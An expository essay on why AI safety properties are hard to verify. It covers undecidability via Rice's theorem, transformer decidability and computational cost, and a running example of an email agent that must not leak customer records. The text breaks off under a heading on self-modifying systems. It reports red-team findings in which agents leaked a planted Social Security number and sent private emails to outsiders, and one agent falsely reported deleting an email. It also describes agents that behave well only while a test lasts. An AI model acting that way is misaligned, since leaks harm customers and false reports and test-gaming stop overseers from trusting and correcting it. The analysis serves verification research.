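# Why properties of AI systems are hard to verify: undecidability, intractability, limited observation, bounded resources and adversaries

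## What it means to verify a property of an AI system

In computer science, verifying a property of a system means establishing that the system has it, for example that a circuit multiplies correctly or that a program never reaches a state in which all its parts wait for each other. Engineers can test the system by running it on examples and looking at what happens. They can also prove the property by deriving it logically from a description of the system, usually with the help of software. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use such proofs on their hardware and software.

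Developers mostly use testing to check whether an AI system has a property. Current AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so there is no readable program from which to derive the property. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, rates the available tests as unreliable, both for what models can do and for how they tend to behave, and adds that developers cannot anticipate every later failure by testing before release.

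### The parts of a verification problem

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle its customer service mailbox. The agent is a program built around a language model, a neural network that produces text. It reads incoming mail, looks up customers in a database and sends replies, at each step carrying out the action the model's output calls for. Before turning it on, the company wants assurance that the agent will never send a customer record outside the company.

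Real agents have failed at much the same task. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents their own email accounts and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. One agent managed a mailbox in which the team had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. The agent refused to give the Social Security number to someone other than its owner, but when asked for the full email, it sent all of it, including the number. Another agent gave someone its owner didn't know a file listing the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, and then the text of nine of them.

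Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and outputs yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. A "yes" sometimes comes with a certificate, which is evidence that lets others check the answer with little computation. Wing writes the question of whether system M satisfies property P in environment E as E, M ⊨ P.

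For the email agent, somebody has to decide whether M is the language model alone or also includes its instructions, its tools and any filter on outgoing mail. The choice of M matters even for a neural network alone. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that existing proofs concern an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. With rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In one common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. They built networks in which such differences trigger hidden behaviour, and these networks misled every verifier they tried.

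The environment is everything the agent deals with: who writes to it, what they write, and where its messages go. If one employee's mailbox forwards everything to a private account, an internal message the agent sends to that employee ends up outside the company. If the model of the environment omits this forwarding rule, the verdict will be wrong about the company even though it is correct for the model.

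The specification is the exact written form of the property. For example, a specification could say that in no run does the agent send a message containing a field of the customer table to an address outside the company's domain. A run is one full course of the system's behaviour, from its start onwards. An agent that posts the table on a public web page satisfies this specification, which shows how much a specification can differ from what its writer intended.

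The verifier is whoever or whatever must give the answer. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) lists individual mathematicians, research communities, proof-checking programs and mixtures of these, and notes that any of them can make mistakes, so each needs another verifier to check it. An agent's own report is poor evidence. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but the agent's owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

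Verification ends with a verdict. Many tools for neural networks allow a third result besides pass and fail. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the possible results as "holds", "violated" and "unknown".

### Sound and complete verifiers

One of the two errors a verifier can make is a false pass. Suppose the company sends its agent a thousand ordinary customer emails, sees no leak and passes it. But the agent leaks whenever somebody asks for a whole email thread, which none of the test emails did.

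Suppose the company instead adopts a strict rule that rejects every agent that can both read customer records and send mail outside the company. The rule also rejects an agent whose only outside message is a fixed sentence confirming receipt. This is a false rejection, because that agent cannot leak a record.

A verifier is sound if it never passes a system that lacks the property, and complete if it passes every system that has it. The strict rule is sound but incomplete. The thousand-email test is complete because an agent that never leaks will always pass, but it is unsound because an agent that leaks may pass too. Szász and colleagues make the same observation about programs that search for inputs on which a neural network errs. A program that answers "true" whenever it finds no such input is complete, but its answer doesn't prove that none exists.

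Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, notes that a bank can stop all card fraud by refusing every transaction, and can serve every honest customer by approving every transaction. In program analysis, Meyer considers soundness more important because a missed error does more damage than a false alarm. But people stop reading a tool's warnings when most of them are false, so a sound tool must also be nearly complete before anyone will use it.

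The meanings of "sound" and "complete" depend on which outcome counts as the good one. Meyer gives the example of a tool that looks for unreachable code and wrongly flags some reachable code. If the tool advises programmers on style, the mistake is a false alarm and the tool is incomplete. In a compiler that deletes whatever the tool flags, the same mistake removes working code, so the tool is unsound. Usage also varies between authors. The 2019 survey calls a method complete only if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not there, while Szász and colleagues require only that it confirm every true property. For the email agent, the good outcome is that records stay inside, and a pass means that they do.

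### All inputs and most inputs

Because the company's rule contains the word "never", it covers every email that anyone could write, including ones nobody would think of. Wing notes that classical verification deals with claims of this form, such as that a program returns a positive number for every input value, or that it does not lock up for any sequence of steps.

For a system that has learned from data, such claims are often stronger than anyone can establish, or even needs. A model is meant to work on the kind of data the world produces, not on arbitrary noise. Wing therefore proposes including the data in the question, as D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the inputs over which the property should hold. A claim about most inputs might then be that if incoming mail follows the distribution D, the chance that one email triggers a leak is below one in 10,000.

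This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. An agent that handles 2,000 emails a day and leaks at that rate will leak once every five days on average. The guarantee also stops holding when the emails no longer follow D, for instance when somebody finds a message that causes a leak and sends it repeatedly. Somebody also has to justify the assumption that the emails follow D. Wing observes that the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model, which would make the check partly circular.

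### Safety properties and liveness properties

The properties "the agent never sends a record outside" and "every customer eventually gets a reply" require different kinds of evidence. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this difference precise. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. A program has a property if all its runs are in the set.

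A safety property means that something bad never happens. Formally, if a run violates the property, then some finite beginning of that run is enough to guarantee the violation, whatever follows. The email rule is a safety property. Once the agent has sent a record, nothing it does later can undo the violation, and the log up to that moment shows it.

A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. One example is the rule that every customer eventually gets a reply. A customer who has waited three years may still hear back tomorrow, so no finite log can show a violation. With a deadline, as in "every customer gets a reply within two days", the rule becomes a safety property, because a log can show that a customer waited two days without a reply.

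Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, the safety part is the set of runs whose every finite beginning can be extended to a run in P. The liveness part is P together with all runs outside the safety part, so the two parts intersect in exactly P. The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a run in it. If a beginning can be extended to a run in P, that run is also in the liveness part. Otherwise, every continuation of the beginning is outside the safety part and therefore in the liveness part.

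The company needs both kinds of property, because an agent that never sends anything keeps the email rule but is useless. "Safety" also has a narrower meaning here than in "AI safety". A property such as serving requests in the order they arrive can be a safety property in this sense without concerning anything dangerous.

One leaked record is enough to refute a safety property such as the email rule, but even a long log with no leaks doesn't show that the agent's next email will comply. Shapira and colleagues give as a reason for their method that a single counterexample establishes a weakness, whereas showing robustness takes extensive positive evidence.

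Some demands fall outside this scheme because no single run can violate them. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the rule "no writing to the network after reading from a file" as a property of single runs, and the email rule closely resembles it. The demand that outsiders learn nothing about the records is different. Suppose the agent answers "I cannot discuss that person" about customers and "I know of no such person" about everyone else. It never sends a record, yet anybody can find out who is a customer by comparing the two replies. To catch this, a verifier has to compare runs. An average over all runs, such as a leak rate, is also a property of the whole system rather than of any single run.

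### Five obstacles

The check on the email agent could fail for five different reasons.

- The question may be undecidable. If the agent can write and run programs of its own with no limit on memory or time, then by Rice's theorem, a result of 1953, no algorithm gives the right answer for every such agent.
- The question may be intractable. For a neural network of fixed size an algorithm exists, but the cost of every known one can grow so fast with the size of the network that the answer would come too late to be of use.
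- The verifier may not see enough. If it reads the mail log and the agent can also leak through web requests, then a leaking agent and a safe one can produce the same log, which makes them indistinguishable to this verifier.
- The verifier may have too few tests. A leak that one email in a million sets off will probably not show up in ten thousand trials, even if the verifier sees everything that happens in each of them.
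- An adversary may work against the check. A vendor who wants the sale can tune the agent to the known tests, and an agent that can recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

Researchers in separate fields have studied these obstacles under different assumptions about what the verifier has. In computability theory, the verifier has the complete program and unlimited time. In complexity theory, the verifier also has the program, but the number of steps counts. In control engineering, the verifier typically knows a machine's equations but can read only some of its instruments. In reliability statistics, the verifier can work from a sample of trials without knowing how the system works inside. In cryptography, the party supplying the evidence may lie. A theorem from one field applies to an AI system only if that field's assumptions hold for the system.

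Writers on AI often group these results together without stating the assumptions behind each one. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, at least sort several dozen of them by mechanism, with Rice's theorem under "deduction" and the limits on observing a machine's inner state under "indistinguishability". Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, calls both undecidability and intractability "unverifiability", though he acknowledges that they differ, and also treats finite tests, limited time and restricted observation as instances of one phenomenon. The differences matter in practice to the company with the email agent. A log of web requests would expose the hidden channel but wouldn't help with a slow algorithm, and a faster computer would help with the algorithm but wouldn't expose the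 channel.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) more carefully separates a barrier of computation from a barrier of information, but its assumptions about the verifier's access to the system change partway through. Its toy system outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 respond identically to every input outside the interval between those values, so a verifier that can only send queries cannot tell the aligned system from the misaligned one if all its queries miss that interval. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that can read the threshold only has to compare it with 0.05.

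## Undecidability: what Rice's theorem rules out

No single method can determine, for every agent a vendor could offer, whether it will ever send a customer record outside the company, even if the company has each agent's complete source code and unlimited time to study it.

A decision procedure for a question is an algorithm that takes any case of the question, stops after finitely many steps and gives the correct yes-or-no answer. For example, trial division is a decision procedure for whether a number is prime. A decision procedure for a property of programs is a sound and complete verifier that always reaches a verdict. A question is undecidable if it has no decision procedure.

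Only a question with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. For one particular agent, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

### The halting theorem

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof. Suppose a procedure H solves the problem. Then a programmer can write a program Q that takes the text of any program p as input and uses H to find out whether p would stop when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, Q loops forever, and if the answer is no, Q stops. When Q is run on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H's answer is that Q stops, and it stops if H's answer is that Q does not stop. H is wrong in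 both cases, so H cannot exist.

Neither the halting problem nor this proof appears in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, although many textbooks credit the theorem to it. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) traces the statement to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing knew a proof by 1953, when he explained one to Christopher Strachey. Strachey forgot the details but later published a version a few lines long in a letter to a computing journal (Strachey, 1965).

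In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether the machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. The company's question is almost the same, with a leaked record in place of the 0. Hamkins and Nenu explain that Turing's printing problem is as hard as the halting problem, because a programmer can make any program print a special symbol just before it stops, or stop as soon as it prints one.

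### Rice's theorem and the email agent

For any program T, a programmer can write an agent that first runs T in a sandbox, a closed environment from which T cannot send anything. If T halts, the agent then emails a customer record to an outside address. The agent therefore leaks data if and only if T halts.

Suppose the company had a decision procedure for leaks. Anyone could then find out whether T halts, without running T or the agent, by pasting T into the template for the two-step agent and giving the result to the leak checker. T halts if the checker outputs "leaks" and runs forever if it outputs "never leaks". The leak checker would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

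The same argument works beyond leaking, for any property of programs that meets two conditions. First, the property depends only on what a program does, so two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. Second, some programs have the property and others don't.

A silent program runs forever without doing anything visible. If it lacks the property, we can choose a program Y that has it and build a new program that runs T in the sandbox and then behaves like Y. If T halts, the new program behaves like Y and has the property. Otherwise, it behaves like the silent program and lacks the property. A procedure that decides whether a program has the property would therefore also decide whether T halts. If the silent program has the property, we choose a Y that lacks it, and the same argument works with the answers exchanged. For the email rule, the silent program complies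 and Y is an agent that leaks.

The proof needs both conditions. Without the second condition, there might be no Y to choose. The first is needed because the new program contains the text of T, so its code differs from Y's. "The code contains no instruction for sending mail" is a property of the code, and a verifier can decide it by reading the code from beginning to end.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the theorem for programs that list whole numbers. It covers any property of the listed sets that is "possessed by some, but not all" of them. The email rule instead concerns actions that an agent takes while it runs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a version for such actions, in a setting where an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper must decide which may run.

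In Pérez-Acle's version, behaviour means the sequence of visible actions, without their timing. Two agents can send the same messages at different speeds, so "the agent leaks within its first million steps" is not a property of behaviour in this sense. That property is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the agent for a million steps and check for a leak.

### Confirming a leak and confirming that there is none

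No algorithm can decide whether an agent leaks, but it is easier to establish that an agent leaks than that it never does. The email rule is a safety property, so a tester who runs a leaking agent for long enough will see the leak. If the leak depends on the incoming mail, the tester can work through all possible sequences of messages, adding new sequences and running each one for more steps as time goes on, and will eventually trigger the leak.

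A log without leaks never confirms that the agent is safe, and no method can confirm every agent that never leaks without also confirming some that do. If such a method existed, the company could run it alongside the test, and eventually either the method would confirm the agent or the test would find a leak. Together they would decide, for every agent, whether it ever leaks, and no procedure can do that.

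Certificates have the same limit, because if every safe agent had a finite certificate that a program could check, a computer could confirm every safe agent by trying all possible certificates until it found a valid one. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, is true. It passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program based on the false claim that all squares are below one million failed at step 1,001.

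Programs that misbehave without being designed to usually do so sooner. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent ever performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30 percent of those that performed it. A 128-step test missed none, whatever the program's length. These programs were random strings of simple instructions, so we can't infer from them how soon a real agent would leak.

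For some properties, no method can confirm either answer in every case. One example is the rule that every customer eventually gets a reply, when the number of customers is unlimited. Suppose an agent handles customer number n by running a program T for n steps, and replies only if T is still running at that point. If T runs forever, every customer gets a reply. If T halts after 500 steps, customer 500 and all later customers never get one. A method that could confirm the rule for every agent that obeys it could therefore also confirm that T runs forever whenever it does. Running T alongside that method would then decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

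Confirming violations of the rule is no easier. Suppose another agent runs T and answers users only after T halts. If T never halts, the agent breaks the rule by never answering, so a method that confirmed every violation would again confirm that T runs forever.

The demand that outsiders cannot find out who is a customer has the same difficulty, if outsiders can see the agent's messages but not how long it takes to send them. An agent could answer questions about customers immediately with "I cannot discuss that person", and give the same answer about anyone else only after T halts. If T runs forever, the agent answers only questions about customers, which reveals who they are. But an observer can never be sure that a missing reply won't arrive later. No method can confirm every agent that meets the demand either, because an agent could instead run T first and publish the customer list if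 T halts.

Turing's main undecidable problem in 1936, whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, was of this harder kind. Lucas shows that even a device that correctly answered every question about halting would not be enough to decide it, as do Hamkins and Nenu.

### Three misreadings

Some particular programs can be verified despite Rice's theorem, though some readers conclude otherwise. Rice himself wrote that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The online forum question *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source code* asks whether the theorem prevents one agent from learning anything reliable about another by reading its code. One reply points out that a program containing only "return 0" provably halts. Likewise, the agent that only ever confirms receipt provably never leaks a record.

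*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), answers a paper that applies Rice's theorem to AI safety. The response makes the same point by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

A much larger counterexample comes from Turing machines, simple model computers with a fixed table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled which machines with five states and two tape symbols halt when they start on a blank tape. They reduced about 16.7 trillion machines to 181,385,789 that needed examining, and the proof-checking program Coq verified the result for each one. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One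 of the 13 enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine step by step.

Some individual programs have properties that cannot be proved from a given set of axioms, though Rice's theorem is not the reason. A programmer can write a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove this from ZF alone. The bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* lists a machine with only 230 states, found in October 2026, that cannot be proved in ZF either to halt or to run forever. An agent that leaks when it finds a contradiction in ZF is safe if ZF is consistent, but the company would have to assume more than ZF to prove it safe.

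The theorem also does not apply to systems with a fixed finite memory, because its proof requires that T can use unlimited memory. If the whole agent, including its position in its own program, fits in 20 bits, it has at most 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. If it runs for that many steps without input and does not leak, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same steps forever. If it reads incoming mail one character at a time, each state has only finitely many possible successors, and a computer can search all the states it could reach. Pérez-Acle used this method to sort all 2,744 models of a simple three-state system and found that 1,850 obey the safety rule and 894 break it.

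An ordinary computer has finite memory, so the question is decidable, but the decision procedure may take far too long to use. An agent with just 300 bits of memory can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. There is also no general shortcut. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which correctly answers, for every program, whether the program breaks the rule within 2ᵐ steps must itself take on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some programs. An agent that can rent more storage whenever it needs it has no fixed limit on its memory, so the argument from repeated states does not cover it.

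The theorem also does not exclude verifiers that sometimes answer "don't know", because it concerns only procedures that give a correct yes or no in every case. Suppose the company's verifier passes an agent if its code contains no instruction for sending mail, rejects it if it leaks within the first million steps of a test run, and otherwise answers "don't know". This verifier always finishes and is never wrong.

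Such verifiers can settle most cases. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that take a Turing machine and return "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown", each built to recognise one type of endless behaviour. Pérez-Acle tried similar methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language. The methods settled the safety question for 98.2 percent of the programs and made no errors.

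No verifier of this sort can always avoid answering "don't know". Suppose an agent runs the verifier on its own code, leaks a record if the code passes, and otherwise does nothing. Either verdict would be wrong, since the agent leaks if passed and does nothing if rejected. A verifier that always finishes and never errs must therefore answer "don't know", even though the agent then does nothing and is safe. Pérez-Acle built a program on this principle for each of four sound checkers. None of the checkers certified the program built against it, and each program was less than a thousand characters longer than its checker.

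The company could add this agent to a list of approved exceptions, but that would create a new verifier, and somebody could build another such agent against it. Random answers do not remove the problem either. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider AI systems that always finish, may abstain, and are right as often as their stated confidence implies. For every such system, they construct a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

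## Whether the safety of an AI system is undecidable

Several authors conclude from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can verify the safety of advanced AI systems. Their argument depends on three premises: the systems can carry out any computation that a program can, the verifier must handle every such system, and safety is a non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning that some systems have it and others lack it.

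### Versions of the argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) gives the best-known version of this argument. It considers a control program that must stop a superintelligent machine if the machine would harm people and otherwise let it run. The control program has to decide whether a program R, given data D about the state of the world, will harm anyone. The proof that no algorithm can decide this is the one given above for leaks, but with a program that runs an arbitrary program T and then harms people.

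To apply this to a superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine can simulate every program on every input and that at least one action available to it harms people. These assumptions only describe what the machine can do. An email agent that can run any program in a sandbox, but can send only a fixed confirmation, never leaks a record. Predicting harm is as hard as the halting problem only if the machine would harm people once the program it was running halts. CSER makes a similar point about people, who could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but who choose what to work out for reasons.

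Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, define safety using a judge, a program that reads an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They show that no verifier can decide, for every AI model, whether the judge would approve all its outputs, even if the verifier can read the model's code. Their counterexample is a model that gets the verifier's verdict on its own code and then does the opposite, like the agent that leaks only if it passes. They emphasize that the result is about verifying arbitrary models, and recommend building systems with guarantees from the start.

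Agarwal gives each system an alignment score between 0 and 1 and counts it as aligned if the score is high enough. The score depends only on the system's output for each input. In Agarwal's example, a system that always outputs 1 is aligned and a system that always outputs 0 is not, so the property is non-trivial. Agarwal bases the premise about computing power on proofs that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can simulate any Turing machine.

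Gumbau Mezquita also argues that finite hardware does not make verification possible. He uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no method can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. Any method for confirming that safety rules hold on finite computers of every size would therefore miss some rules that do hold. But a company's computer has a fixed size, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that an algorithm can decide the question for a single finite system, though it may need an impractical amount of computation.

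Pérez-Acle applies the argument to a gatekeeper who uses a rulebook to judge an AI assistant's programs. Every permission must come with a certificate that a program can check. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook of n bits fails to permit some safe program of about n bits. This program is again built to contradict the verdict on itself. It searches for a certificate that permits it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook has no such certificate, because it would permit an unsafe program. The program therefore searches forever and is safe.

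### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the list itself. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses this measure to argue that every fixed proof system fails to certify some acceptable behaviour. Each behaviour in the argument is a single interaction, consisting of an input, the system's output and the policy the output should obey.

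The proof adapts a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose that a sound proof system, which takes 10,000 bits to describe, proves that some interaction obeys the policy and has a complexity above one million bits. Then a program can go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the interaction. The program contains only the proof system, a few fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes 20 bits, so it is little more than 10,000 bits long. This contradicts the proven statement, which implies that any program that prints the interaction is longer than a million bits. The proof system therefore cannot prove any such statement.

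Hasan's conclusion that the system cannot certify all complex interactions that obey the policy does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proving that an interaction both complies and is highly complex, but a verifier only has to prove that it complies. For example, if the policy says that a reply must not contain a customer number, a program can check this by reading the whole reply, however long and random the customer's email was. Any ordinary proof system can turn the steps of that check into a proof. Pérez-Acle's limit on rulebooks does hold, because his gatekeeper has to judge everything a program will ever do, whereas Hasan's verifier judges one finished interaction.

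### Is safety a property of behaviour?

The email rule is non-trivial and depends only on what the agent does, so it meets the conditions of Rice's theorem. "Harms nobody" meets them only once a model of the environment is fixed, because the same message can be harmless in one company and a leak in another that forwards its mail.

Other definitions of safety concern what a system is trying to achieve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes misalignment as a deviation in a system's behaviour or in its objectives. If two systems could behave identically in every situation and still have different objectives, then having the right objectives is not a property of behaviour, and Rice's theorem does not cover it. This would hardly help a verifier, who would need some way to read objectives from the system's internals.

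### Must the verifier handle every system?

CSER argues that developers only have to verify the system they choose to build. They can design that system not to run arbitrary programs. According to CSER, it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose result nobody can predict even in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) likewise describes the containment theorem as a result "only for arbitrary programs".

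Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that restricting the class of programs does not help with superintelligent machines, because people write these in languages that can express any program, equip them with powerful sensors and give them the state of the world as input. But using such a language does not make a program hard to verify, since the agent that only confirms receipt could be written in the same language. Alfonseca and colleagues also mentioned about 40 small Turing machines that nobody had yet proved to run forever, and suggested that a superintelligent machine would be harder to analyse. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues have since determined whether each machine of that size halts.

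CSER's reply works best for software that engineers write by hand, because they can choose a structure that makes the proof easy. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and a developer who picks one trained model may not know how to prove anything about it. CSER accepts that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and claims only that the theorem does not make prediction impossible.

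A single agent can also raise infinitely many questions, one for each email it could receive. Suppose the email agent runs any program that a customer sends, and emails a customer record when the program halts. No algorithm can decide, for every incoming email, whether that email will cause a leak. The company's question, whether any email can cause a leak, is easier, and for this agent the answer is plainly yes.

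The premise is most realistic for a gatekeeper like Pérez-Acle's, because the company chose the agent but not the programs that the agent will write. The company can still refuse every program that it cannot verify, but it will then refuse some safe and useful ones. How often this happens depends on what the agent writes. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical" and says that his theorems do not imply that deployed agents fail. Großmann cites several such theorems to support the claim that alignment is not solvable, but also notes that they describe the worst case and leave open whether a particular restricted system is hard to verify.

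### Can a deployed model run every program?

Agarwal concedes that a language model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision falls outside Rice's theorem. The context window is the longest text the model can read at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the window holds 1,000 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible full windows. An algorithm could decide any question about the model's next token by trying every window, though no computer could finish. For such models, Agarwal relies instead on the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks, which concerns the computing time verification needs.

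The proofs that transformers can simulate every program allow some resource to grow without limit. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) keep the number and precision of the weights fixed, but the context window must be as long as the simulated program's memory. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) let the model write intermediate text of any length, and look back over all of it, before it answers. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) object that most such proofs describe a family of ever larger models, whereas a developer deploys one model of fixed size.

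### Hard attention and softmax attention

Other researchers leave out the intermediate text and ask whether a text of any length exists for which a transformer gives a certain output. For the email agent, this could be the output that starts sending a customer record. Whether this question is decidable depends on how the researchers mathematically model attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text.

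At each position, the transformer computes a score for every position it can attend to. With unique hard attention, it takes information only from the position with the highest score, and a fixed rule such as "choose the leftmost" breaks ties. With softmax attention, it takes a weighted average over all these positions, weighting a position with score s in proportion to eˢ. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, unique hard attention uses only the one with score 2, while softmax attention gives them weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

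For unique hard attention, the question is decidable, but Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that it is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm with an exponential amount of memory can answer it, but no algorithm can answer every case with much less. They construct transformers that accept only a complete record of a machine counting through all numbers with 2ⁿ binary digits. Attention lets the transformer compare each position with the matching position in the previous step and check that the machine changed it correctly. The size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 6 that is more than 10¹⁹ symbols, so a tester who tries only shorter texts will never see the transformer accept one.

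For softmax attention, the same question is undecidable if the numbers inside the transformer can become more precise as the text gets longer. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues prove this for transformers with only two attention layers in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025). Their proof uses polynomial equations such as x² − 2y² = 1, where x and y must be whole numbers. No algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970.

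The transformer in the proof accepts a text if x² − 2y² = 1, where x and y are the numbers of a's and b's in the text. For example, it accepts "aaabb" because x = 3, y = 2 and 9 − 8 = 1. When all scores are equal, softmax attention computes a plain average, so the transformer can calculate the share of the N positions that are a's, x/N. By averaging again, it can multiply shares and calculate (x² − 2y² − 1)/N², which is zero when the equation holds. A verifier that could tell whether such a transformer accepts at least one text could also tell whether its equation has a solution.

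This construction needs more precision as the text gets longer because the transformer must distinguish zero from 1/N². At a million positions, 1/N² is 10⁻¹². Each doubling of the text requires about two more bits, so any fixed number of bits is eventually too few. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) gives an algorithm for transformers with fixed-width arithmetic, including some with softmax attention, but finds that the general question remains undecidable if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

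Real language models use softmax attention and fixed precision, so each theorem matches them in one respect. Unique hard attention cannot do everything that softmax attention can. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that no transformer with unique hard attention can determine which of two symbols occurs more often in texts of every length, which softmax attention can do by averaging. But precision matters more for decidability, and Bergsträßer and colleagues say that their results carry over to fixed precision, which they consider closest to real hardware. Their model is therefore the better guide to whether the question about the transformer alone is decidable. It is, though answering it may take too much computation.

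A deployed model also has a limit on the length of its input. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that, under such a limit, it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a two-layer transformer avoids a given output on all permitted inputs. A verifier can quickly check whether a given text triggers the output, but nobody knows a fast general method for confirming that no permitted text does.

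### Tools and external memory

An agent consists of a model and a program that decides what text the model sees at each step, stores text that does not fit in the model's input and carries out the actions. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model stops after a fixed number of tokens, but an agent that keeps calling it in a loop may never stop.

Cui and colleagues work out how much computational power the surrounding program adds to a model with a fixed window and fixed precision. If the program replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the whole system can use only a fixed amount of memory. The program can instead keep the whole text in a queue. At each step the model reads the first few tokens, and the program deletes the first one and adds the model's new token at the end, so the system has more memory when the input is longer. If the model can read and write an external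 memory of unlimited size, or call a tool that runs Python code, the system can carry out any computation.

The table gives the consequences for the email agent. It shows whether one algorithm can answer the question for every agent of that type, assuming unlimited storage wherever the design sets no limit.

| What the program around the model does | Will this email cause a leak? | Can any email cause a leak? |
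|---|---|---|
| Summarises old text | Decidable | Decidable |
| Keeps the text in a queue | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Provides unlimited memory or runs code | Undecidable | Undecidable |

With a queue, the second question is undecidable because emails can be of any length. Suppose an agent treats each email as a possible transcript of a program T running until it halts. The agent checks the transcript step by step and leaks a customer record if the transcript is correct. Some email then causes a leak if and only if T halts. The check needs only about as much memory as the email, and Cui and colleagues show that a model with a window of two tokens can do such computations. A fixed window and finite precision therefore do not guarantee that safety is decidable unless the company also limits the length of emails or the memory outside the model.

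Melo and colleagues consider the objection that any real storage is finite. They reply that checking one computer exhaustively would take a much bigger computer, which would itself need to be checked by an even bigger one. The first part of this reply concerns the resources that checking requires, so it supports intractability, not undecidability. The second part is doubtful, because the bigger computer could run a short search program that people can verify without searching through all of that computer's states.

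### Systems that modify themselves

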